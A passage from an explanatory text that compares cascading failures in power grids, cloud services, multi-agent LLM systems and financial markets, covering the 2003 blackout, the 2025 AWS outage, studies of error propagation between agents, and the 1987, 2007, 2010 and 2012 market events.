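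At 13:31 a 597 MW generator on the shore of Lake Erie shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power to replace its output. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in its control room stalled. Unprocessed data piled up, and at 14:41 the server running the software failed. A backup server took over as designed, but it also took on the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and assumed everything was working again without checking with the operators. The alarms were still frozen. For more than an hour, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, they saw no sign of it on their own system and did not pursue it.

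At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and tripped. Investigators later simulated more than 800 contingencies for the moment before the trip and found none that would have broken a limit. After the trip, the system no longer met the N-1 criterion. Losing a second line, Hanna–Juniper, would have pushed a third past its emergency rating, and losing the Perry nuclear plant would have pushed two lines past theirs. Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, but its operators did not know the grid was insecure. They had not noticed the trip, and the company did not routinely run contingency studies during operation.

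MISO, the regional coordinator, should have been able to warn them. But its analysis software had given no useful results since 12:15. An analyst had turned off the automatic updates to fix a data error and forgotten to turn them back on. After someone noticed this at about 14:40, the software still could not find a solution, because its model included a line in southern Ohio that had already tripped.

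The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree and failed at 15:32, 26 minutes after the first line failed. The load on a third line, Star–South Canton, jumped from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and the line tripped at 15:41. Lower-voltage lines then began to fail under the extra load. By 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Even that may have been too late, and nobody did it. At 16:06 the overloaded Sammis–Star line tripped, its load moved to lines in neighbouring areas, and relays there disconnected lines and generators in a cascade that no one could control.

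The overload models fit the later stages well, but not the first three line failures. Those lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. A line sags as it heats up, so the extra load probably contributed to the second and third failures, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The lines had less capacity than their ratings implied. FirstEnergy's ratings also assumed a cooling breeze of 6.3 feet per second, but the wind in parts of the Akron area that afternoon was between 0 and 2 feet per second. A grid can pass an N-1 study based on such ratings and still not survive the next failure.

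### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overloaded power line trips and stops carrying power, but an overloaded computer service often keeps running while its work becomes useless. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80, a margin of 25%. Programs that get no answer within a few seconds try again, up to twice. During a brief fault no request succeeds, so the 80 requests become 240 attempts a second. When the fault ends, the service still receives 240 attempts a second and can handle only 100. Its queue grows so long that each answer arrives after the program that requested it has timed out and sent the request again.

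This flood of repeated requests is a retry storm. The service can stay overloaded indefinitely, although it could handle the 80 requests that people want answered. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, an overload that persists after its trigger is gone. Engineers can end it by stopping the retries, emptying the queue or holding new requests below about 33 a second, so that even three attempts at each would fit within the capacity. They can then let normal traffic return.

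Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a failure of this type in October 2025, which it describes in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Late on 19 October, two copies of a program that maintains network addresses interfered with each other and deleted the northern Virginia region's address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours later.

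One of the systems that relied on the database manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. The manager must check in with each server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and without a lease it can't start new virtual machines there. While the database was unreachable, leases expired across the region. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting new work and restarting the manager's computers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

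The delay had created a backlog in another system, which sets up network connections for new virtual machines, so some machines went into service before their connections worked. Automatic health checks, which remove faulty machines from service, began to alternate between failing and passing, and removed healthy machines. The switching also overloaded the health-check system, and this triggered the removal of still more capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after they had fixed the original fault. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

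The health checks are a protection system, and like a faulty relay, they disconnected healthy components when the system most needed them. Amazon has since announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines, can remove in such an event. It also plans to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test the server manager's recovery as well as its normal operation. Testing recovery matters for contingency planning in general, because a test that removes the database and checks what stops working would have missed the longest part of this outage, which began when the database returned. Amazon's account still leaves gaps. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* asks, for example, why one copy of the address program had slowed down.

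### Load and capacity for agents

In an agent network, load is the work that reaches a component in a given time, and capacity is the most that the component can finish in that time. Several limits can determine capacity, and two of them involve tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Limit | What uses it up | What happens at the limit | How to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
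| Rate limit: a provider's cap on requests or tokens per minute | Calls from every agent on the account | The provider refuses calls, and agents wait or retry | Agree a higher cap, or use another provider |
| Queue | Tasks that arrive faster than agents finish them | Results come too late, or the queue rejects new tasks | Start more agents |
| Token budget | Everything the agents read and write | All agents that share the budget stop | Authorise more spending |
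| Reviewers' time | Outputs that a person must approve | A backlog grows, or people check less carefully | Find and train more reviewers |

Overload is less abrupt among agents than in a grid, and easier to miss, because work can wait in a queue, while a grid can store little electricity. Suppose three reviewers can each check 20 code changes an hour, and agents produce 50. The reviewers' capacity exceeds demand by 20%, but it would have to exceed demand by 50% to cover the absence of one reviewer. If one is ill, the backlog grows by 10 changes an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. Nothing shuts down automatically, but the reviewers may start to approve changes they have barely read, and the overload then becomes a problem of false information ("When agents accept and pass on errors").

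Agents can also add to the load when something fails. A conventional program retries only the request that failed, but an agent that fails near the end of a long task may start the whole task again and use almost twice as many tokens. An agent may also write a program that keeps retrying, as agents did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. Retry limits therefore have to cover both agents and the programs they write.

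Orchestrators and shared services resemble the hubs in Motter and Lai's model because so much of the work passes through them. Giving every worker agent 20% more capacity would do little for a network whose orchestrator fails. But the software's designer can decide where a failed agent's work goes. Unlike power on a grid, a stalled agent's tasks can wait in the queue until an agent has room for them. This delays some results but keeps the other agents from overloading.

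Designers could also estimate a propagation rate from logs, much as Dobson and Carreras did from outage records, but with time gaps suited to software. Dobson calculated that about 1,000 cascades, including those that stop immediately, are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied had fewer than 500 a year. A busy agent network might record 1,000 failures much sooner, but a new model or tool could make the older records misleading.

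Agent networks differ most from grids in how quickly they can add capacity. A new transmission line takes years to build, while a business can normally rent another virtual machine within minutes. An agent network might therefore run with little spare capacity and rely on corrective action after a failure.

During the Amazon outage, however, customers trying to start new virtual machines got errors for insufficient capacity or too many requests. Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, lost some of its own machines and could not replace them. Its engineers shed load, holding back less urgent work so that the rest could continue. A second model provider could be just as hard to reach if every customer of the first switched to it at once. Extra servers also don't help a team that is short of reviewers. Capacity that a business plans to add after a failure should count towards its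 margin only if the same failure can't stop the business from adding it.

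## When agents accept and pass on errors

An agent that has made a mistake usually keeps working and produces output that looks like any other, while a failed power line carries nothing and a crashed service returns no answers. A relay can detect an overload by measuring the current, but no similar measurement can tell a false sentence from a true one. The closest parallel in power grids is the alarm software that froze in 2003, which made an insecure grid look normal to FirstEnergy's operators. The frozen software misled people in one control room, whereas agents routinely turn wrong input into new output for other agents.

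*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs from the first mistake to the visible failure. In 72 of them the agents delivered a wrong result, and the other 23 ended without an answer. The mistake typically passed through five recorded steps before any symptom appeared. Most often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs from one system, Magentic-One, the run contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents never used it. Because the study covers only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch a mistake in time.

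Having another agent check an answer can also make it worse. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent builds on another's answer. The second agent may pass on a wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What one wrong message does

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff, in which one agent drafted an answer and a second gave the final one. The second agent also had the relevant passages or database description, so it could work out the answer itself. The researchers ran it with and without the draft, using five different models as the second agent and five sets of questions. Of the 2,667 cases the second agent got right without the draft, it got 297 (11%) wrong with it. For the worst combination of model and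 question set, the figure was 32%. Many of the drafts were correct, so the rate after a wrong draft must be higher than these averages.

In 77 of the 82 switches that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver copied the sender's specific mistake, so receivers were not just getting confused by extra text. Relabelling the draft as unverified tool output, telling the receiver to put its evidence first, and having it answer once before seeing the draft did little to help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Receivers often cited the right passage in their reasoning and then gave the sender's wrong answer. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, but this requires someone who already knows where it is.

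### Contagion and conformity

Two kinds of model describe how such errors might spread through a larger network. In an epidemic model, each contact has an independent chance of passing on an infection, so extra contacts only add risk. In a threshold model, a node changes once enough of the others it watches have changed.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) presents the best-known threshold model, in which each node switches once a set fraction of its neighbours have switched. With a threshold of a quarter, a node with three neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, while a node with ten switches only once three have. Extra neighbours can therefore protect a node, because each one has less influence. Reid and colleagues describe a similar effect among AI agents, called conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging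 independently.

Watts found that a small disturbance can spread widely only if the nodes that a single neighbour can tip form a connected cluster that spans the network. In densely connected networks most nodes are hard to tip, so large cascades are very rare, but when one occurs it can reach most of the network. Watts compares this with the western US grid, which had withstood many small failures before a cascade in August 1996.

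The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether a designer should add connections. Gong and colleagues' results fit the epidemic model in one respect, since a single wrong message was often sufficient to make an agent accept an error. But their experiment had only one sender, so it can't show whether several correct messages would outweigh a wrong one.

### A growth condition for errors

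Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, applied an epidemic model to networks of agents. They follow one false claim, and sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted it by round *t*, which means that the agent's output states the claim or relies on it. In the next round, this probability becomes

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The product Π runs over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the adoption probability, the chance that one message carrying the claim makes its reader adopt it. δ is the correction rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim within a round. The first part of the equation covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers new adopters.

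Suppose an agent that has not adopted the claim reads one message from each of two other agents, and each of those agents has a 50% chance of holding the claim. If β is 0.4, each message has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of converting the reader. The probability that neither message does is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the reader adopts the claim with probability 0.36.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation reduces to a simple test. Write the network as a matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If five agents all read each other, a message can continue in four ways at every step, and ρ(A) is 4. The claim gains ground at first if

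β × ρ(A) > δ

so that new adoptions outpace corrections.

Epidemiologists have long used this test. As *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) explains, it treats the states of neighbouring nodes as independent, which they are not. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) notes that the true threshold is at least as high as the one the test gives. An infection that falls short of the condition will therefore die out, but one that meets it may die out too.

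To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They did this 20 times for each network shape. The spectral radius can be calculated from the network's shape.

| Network of five agents | ρ(A) | β | δ | β × ρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
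| Mesh: every agent reads every other | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Chain in which some links may run both ways | At least 1 with any two-way link | 0.85 | 0.02 | At least 0.85 with any two-way link | 82% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The correction rates are all close to zero, so agents that had picked up the codeword almost never dropped it. The adoption probability is highest in the chain, where an agent reads one other, and lowest in the mesh, where it reads four. This resembles the dilution in Watts's model, although the experiments are too small to confirm this. Dilution also doesn't help much here, because if the other four agents in the mesh all hold the codeword, the fifth still picks it up with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. But the agents had no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so these values measure copying rather than belief.

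A second experiment used a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues tested groups of three or four agents built with six widely used open-source toolkits, and put the notice in one agent's standing instructions. With five of the toolkits, every agent repeated or relied on the notice, even where one was assigned to review the others' work. With the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. This was a hard test, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions and the other agents probably had little to check the notice against.

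### Where the growth condition fails

The result for the one-way chain in the table contradicts the condition. Each agent reads only the one before it, so no route is longer than the chain, and the spectral radius is zero. That makes β × ρ(A) zero however readily the agents adopt what they read, so the condition predicts no growth. Yet 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword. Xie and colleagues arranged two toolkits, LangChain and MetaGPT, as one-way workflows, and the outdated notice reached 89% and 100% of the agents, respectively.

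If each agent in a chain of five has one chance to adopt an error from the agent before it, with probability 0.92, an error at the first agent reaches the last with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical factory, the error from a misread chart passes down a chain of this kind. Errors can also multiply in a one-way network, even though its spectral radius is zero. If each agent sends its work to three new agents over three stages, one mistake can reach 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 other agents.

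The spectral radius does not capture this because it describes the long run. Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti (2018), in *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks*, show that a disturbance in a hierarchical, mostly one-way network can grow considerably before it dies away. The networks most prone to this have no loops. In a small example from Asllani and Carletti (2017), *Topological resilience in non-normal networked systems*, a disturbance fades steadily on a ring where everything moves in the same direction. Removing one link turns the ring into a chain, and a disturbance that moves much faster than it decays then piles up at the last node before it fades. An agent workflow often ends while the error is still piled up there, because the work stops when the last agent delivers its result.

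Asllani and colleagues also warn that in such networks, small changes to the links can have a large effect on eigenvalues, the numbers that determine the spectral radius. Suppose the last agent in the five-agent chain writes to a shared memory that the first agent reads in one run out of a hundred. Giving this link a weight of 0.01 raises the spectral radius from 0 to 0.01^(1/5), or 0.40. With the chain's fitted values, β × ρ(A) becomes 0.37, far above the correction rate of 0.005. The prediction changes from "no growth" to "growth" because of a link that hardly affects a typical run. This sensitivity is a serious weakness when nobody has an accurate map of the links, as is common with agents.

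The condition is more useful for networks with strong loops, such as a group chat or a team that revises shared drafts over many rounds. There it indicates whether a false claim can persist because agents encounter it again faster than they correct it. It doesn't predict how far an error will spread in a workflow that ends after a few steps, or identify which agents' errors matter most. For a star network built with LangGraph, the condition gives the same result whether an error starts with the supervising agent or a worker, although the supervisor's error reached every agent and the worker's reached only 9.7% of them.

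Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. For a one-way workflow, a designer would do better to estimate the chance that each agent's error reaches the final result.

### Tracing claims to their source

Xie and colleagues also built a software layer that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into individual claims, and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. The layer passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite.

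The layer has three modes for handling the remaining claims, which are uncertain. The fast mode forwards them tagged as unverified, the balanced mode checks those from agents that coordinate or summarise, and the strict mode checks them all. Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three toolkits, using planted false claims, and compared it with three simpler safeguards.

| Safeguard | Runs whose result avoided the error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
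|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing layer, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Filter that accepts or rejects whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Rules on which agent may hand over to which | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

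The last two safeguards kept out many errors, but usually by blocking a usable result as well. The tracing layer let the work continue because it could remove one claim and keep the rest of the message. However, it performed below its average in some settings. With one combination of toolkit and wording, its fast mode kept the error out of only 58% of the results.

The checks helped only when they blocked the claims they rejected, just as a relay that detects a fault in a power grid helps only if the breaker then opens. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but let rejected claims through, 3% of the results avoided the error, about the same as with no safeguard (2%).

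In the experiment, the growth condition also failed in the opposite direction from the chain, by predicting growth that was too slow to matter in a short run. In a LangGraph star network, fast mode reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the error fell from 80% to 18%. In strict mode, the share was 4%. The fitted correction rate was zero in both modes, so the condition still predicted growth, but that growth was only 12% a round in fast mode and 7% in strict mode.

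The tracing layer depends on an accurate record. If a false claim enters the record as confirmed, the layer will send back true claims that contradict it. Xie and colleagues compiled their own knowledge base for the checks, but a business may have no such reference for claims about its plans or customers. In the AI Village, the layer might have tagged the 93 contacts as unverified, but a person or agent would still have had to open the file to see that it was empty. Because every message passes through the layer, its own failure also belongs on the list of contingencies.

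### Predicting the damage from local measurements

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, add up the routes by which an error can reach the final answer, which avoids the problem with chains. They run each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and an AI judge scores how much each agent's input and output have changed. From these pairs of runs, they estimate how changes in earlier agents' messages alter each agent's input, and how much of a change in its input shows up in its output. Each estimate is a matrix because the judge gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.

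The prediction for the whole network is then

change in all outputs = (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) × initial change

The initial change is the change in the output of the agents that receive the planted error. I is the identity matrix, which leaves that change as it is. W contains the effect of each agent's output on the next agent's output, Wᵏ covers the routes *k* steps long, and L is the length of the longest route.

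In a simplified example with one score instead of four, a research agent makes an error, and 0.6 of the resulting change in its output carries over directly into a writer's text. The error also goes to a checking agent, which passes on half of it, and the writer takes up 0.4 of what the checker sends. The predicted change in the writer's text is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the change in the research agent's output.

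Yu and colleagues treat each call to an agent as a separate node. Messages then only go forward in time, so W has no loops and its spectral radius is zero, but the sum can still predict a large change. Even agents that exchange drafts for three rounds form a one-way network in this model. The spectral radius of the same workflow can therefore be zero if the designer treats calls as nodes, or well above zero if the designer treats agents as nodes.

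Yu and colleagues tested their predictions on six ways of arranging agents and three of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models. They ranked the cases from least to most affected and compared the predicted order with the measured one. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.84. A regression from the planted error to the final answer, which ignored the steps in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

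The predicted sizes were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on scores that run from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the direct regression's 0.25 or 0.26. The predictions may also look more accurate than they are, because the judge was told about the planted error, though also told to ignore it.

The estimates can also show where help would improve results most. In a test without planted errors, Yu and colleagues retrieved relevant text for each question and gave it only to the agent their model had identified as the weakest point. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. Giving the text to every agent took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens. Accuracy was then clearly higher with one of the three models, slightly higher with another and slightly lower with the third.

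Like a grid's distribution factors, these matrices let an engineer estimate the effect of a failure across the whole network without causing the failure. But physics determines the distribution factors, whereas Yu and colleagues' numbers are statistical averages that depend on the model, its instructions and the type of question. A business that switches models would have to measure them again, with perhaps 100 paired runs for each agent.

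Grids also conserve power, so each megawatt a lost line carried has to go somewhere else, and it can't go to two places at once. Errors aren't conserved, so if five agents read the same false claim, all of them may adopt it, or none may. Still, a good ranking of cases matters more than accurate sizes when choosing which ones to study more fully ("How a contingency study of an agent network would work").

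### When agents correct each other

Messages between agents can remove errors as well as spread them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) points out that when agents work in sequence and each sees everything the earlier ones wrote, later agents can refine an answer as well as inherit its mistakes. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing a correct draft lowered the receiver's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. But for receivers with their own evidence, the benefit of correct drafts and the harm from wrong ones almost cancelled out, leaving an average effect of −0.6 points.

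Even a wrong draft can be useful. In one question set, Kimi K2.6 wrote wrong drafts for 69 questions that the agent receiving them couldn't answer alone. The drafts raised the receiver's accuracy on these questions by 19 points, often because the reasoning contained the right answer even though the conclusion was wrong. Kimi's wrong drafts also lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points on 18 questions that it could answer alone.

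Yu and colleagues' results look much milder than Xie and colleagues'. An error planted at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The two studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted a claim, while Yu and colleagues marked the final answers. Yu and colleagues' agents also had supporting documents for the questions they answered, so some of them could notice that something was wrong. When every agent that read the shared input received the same planted error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. These networks could often cope with one misinformed agent, but not with a corrupted source that many agents shared ("Why duplicate agents may fail together").

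Automated scoring can mistake corrections for errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes three agents planning a trip together, one with the wrong destination in its instructions. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the AI judge counted the report as another mistake because it mentioned the wrong facts. A benchmark with this flaw would penalise behaviour that stops errors from spreading. Xie and colleagues avoided the flaw by not counting an agent as wrong if it explicitly rejected the false claim.

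Neither Gong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026. Gong and colleagues' receivers ranged from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to newer ones such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, and Yu and colleagues' largest model has 122 billion parameters. Both studies used short tasks with answers that are easy to mark. Agents on a longer project have more chances to discover a contradiction, but also more time to build on an error, as the AI Village agents did for four days.

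Better models will probably make fewer mistakes, but the agents that receive their drafts won't necessarily be more careful. Gong and colleagues tried four drafting models whose accuracy ranged from 37% to 85%. The receiving agents switched wrongly less often when the drafts came from better models, but they still followed the mistakes that remained.

Filtering out suspicious messages also becomes harder to justify as the senders improve, because more of the discarded messages will be correct. On a test where 61% of the drafts were wrong, Gong and colleagues calculated that a filter would do more good than harm if at least 66% of the drafts it removed were wrong. Where only 13% of the drafts were wrong, that threshold rose to 94%.

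## When automated traders react to each other

Unlike AI agents, which pass errors to each other in messages, trading programs affect each other through prices. A small fall in prices can grow into a crash even when the prices are accurate and every program is working as its designer intended.

### How selling feeds on itself

Many investors limit their losses by following rules that require them to sell shares after prices fall. Portfolio insurance is the best-known example. Suppose a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million, the lowest value it wants to reach. The $20 million above the floor is its cushion. The fund keeps three times the cushion, or $60 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and its cushion shrinks to $14 million. It may now hold only $42 million in shares but still has $54 million, so it must sell $12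 million worth.

The sale protects the fund but pushes the price down slightly for everyone else, and funds with similar rules then have to sell too. The loop gain, κ, is the further fall that results when a fall of one percentage point sets off this selling. If the gain stays constant, the falls add up in the same way as the line outages in a cascade, with κ in place of the propagation rate:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ)

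An initial fall of 1% grows to 2% if the gain is 0.5, 5% if it is 0.8 and 20% if it is 0.95. At a gain of 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as new buyers or a trading halt ("Stopping a cascade and restarting afterwards").

In Kohli (2026), *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the gain is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule, and also depends on how much each follower sells and how far a given sale moves the price. Suppose the gain is 0.5 when 5% of the market follows the rule. At 8% it is 0.8, so the same bad news does two and a half times as much damage, and at 10% the loop runs away. A fund that adopts the rule late gets the same nominal protection as an early adopter, and has no easy way of knowing how close the market is to the limit.

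Treating the gain as constant is a simplification. The effect of a large sale on the price tends to grow with the square root of the sale's size, so selling four times as much moves the price only about twice as far. This weakens the loop as the selling continues. But a given sale moves the price further when the market is volatile, or when the firms that normally stand ready to buy have stepped back, so the gain can rise during a crisis. Nobody can calculate a loop gain as reliably as a grid's distribution factors, because the gain depends on how many people are still willing to buy.

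### October 1987: one formula with many users

US share prices fell 31% in four trading days in October 1987, including 22.6% on Monday 19 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the start of the decline to poor trade figures, which raised interest rates, and to a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. The first losses led portfolio insurers to sell whatever the price, as did a few mutual funds whose customers were withdrawing money. Other institutions expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it, which lowered prices further and made the insurers sell again.

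Surprisingly few sellers were enough to drive the loop. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. Only 3% of all publicly traded US shares changed hands during the decline, but the market lost about $1 trillion in value.

Portfolio insurance makes sense when only one fund uses it, because that fund's sales hardly affect the price. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the task force's staff recalls that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, and that firms had sold the strategy to too many investors. Each user counted on finding buyers in a falling market. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity", where liquidity is how easily investors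 can trade without moving the price.

The connection between the stock and futures markets spread the shock, but it also let buyers in one market support prices in the other. Arbitrage traders normally buy in whichever market is cheaper and sell in the other, which keeps the two prices together. On 19 October, this carried the insurers' selling from the futures market into the stock market. After midday, the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system was no longer useful for arbitrage, and prices in the two markets diverged. Losing the connection did not protect either market, and both came close to free fall.

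### August 2007: similar holdings that nobody could see

The funds that suffered in August 2007 were quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by computer. They weren't all following one published formula. Many were "market-neutral", meaning that they bought shares they expected to do well and bet against an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, so that a general rise or fall in the market had little effect on them. Between 6 and 9 August, some of the most successful of these funds reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

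Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that at least one large fund had been forced to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Such a fund has to sell the shares it owns and buy back the shares it has bet against, so the first group falls in price and the second rises. Any other fund with similar positions loses on both, even if it has protected itself against a fall in the whole market. If it then reduces its own positions to limit the losses, it moves prices further in the same direction.

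Khandani and Lo (2008), in a second paper with almost the same title, looked for evidence of this in market data. They simulated portfolios based on five well-known criteria, such as a low share price relative to earnings, and concluded that some funds had probably begun to reduce their positions in July. They also simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had just fallen and selling those that had just risen, which is roughly how market makers make money. The strategy lost money in the week of 6 August, but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo infer that market makers withdrew some of their capital from 8 August, just when the funds needed someone to trade with. With less of that capital in the market, the same sales in the loop began to move prices further.

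The evidence is indirect because hedge funds keep their positions secret, and Khandani and Lo ask readers to be sceptical. But the rebound on 10 August fits their explanation, since prices should recover once forced selling stops. In 2007 they supposed that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved had understood the wider picture. Each fund knew its own holdings, but the danger came from the overlap between funds, which none of them could see. They thought the losses happened because the funds held similar positions and sold at the same time, and that their use of computer models was incidental.

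### May 2010: a large order in a thin market

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made this order the starting point of their joint report on that day's crash.

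The 9% rule relies on high volume meaning plenty of buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. At the height of the crash, high-frequency traders were rapidly selling the same contracts back and forth among themselves, according to the report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with this rule tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If resales push the volume to 60,000, it tries to sell 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared.

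The E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By then, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%. More than 300 individual shares and funds traded at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Part of the selling came from small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price has fallen to a set level.

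Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-Mini trade from that day and the three days before, with the account numbers of both sides. The 16 accounts they classed as high-frequency traders took part in 29% of that day's trading volume, but together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. As prices fell, these traders managed their holdings much as they had on the previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. They did this on calm days too, when it did little harm, so a supervisor who had checked their programs for unusual behaviour would probably have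 found very little.

The cause is still disputed. In his 2010 statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton said there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous and buyers were already scarce. In 2015 US authorities had a British-based trader, Navinder Sarao, arrested for placing large sell orders that he never meant to fulfil. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. In an analysis that appears in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin consider it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. They blame the state of the market and the disruptive way the large order was carried out.

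Another explanation is that trading in US shares is split among many venues. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge found that prices on different venues had stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to crash. Without arbitrage traders to connect the venues, a seller on one can reach only the buyers there. This resembles the afternoon of 19 October 1987, when prices in the stock and futures markets stopped tracking each other.

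These accounts differ over who was to blame, but most depend on the market already being short of buyers. Nautilus argues that such firms make dozens of similar trades a year without trouble. The regulators' report, by contrast, says the sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position that year. Even so, an order of that size might not have caused a crash on a calmer day. A grid planner would want to know the state of the market when the order arrived, just as they would check what equipment was already out of service when a power line failed.

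### August 2012: a server that did not know when to stop

A component did fail at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the old function and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven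 servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

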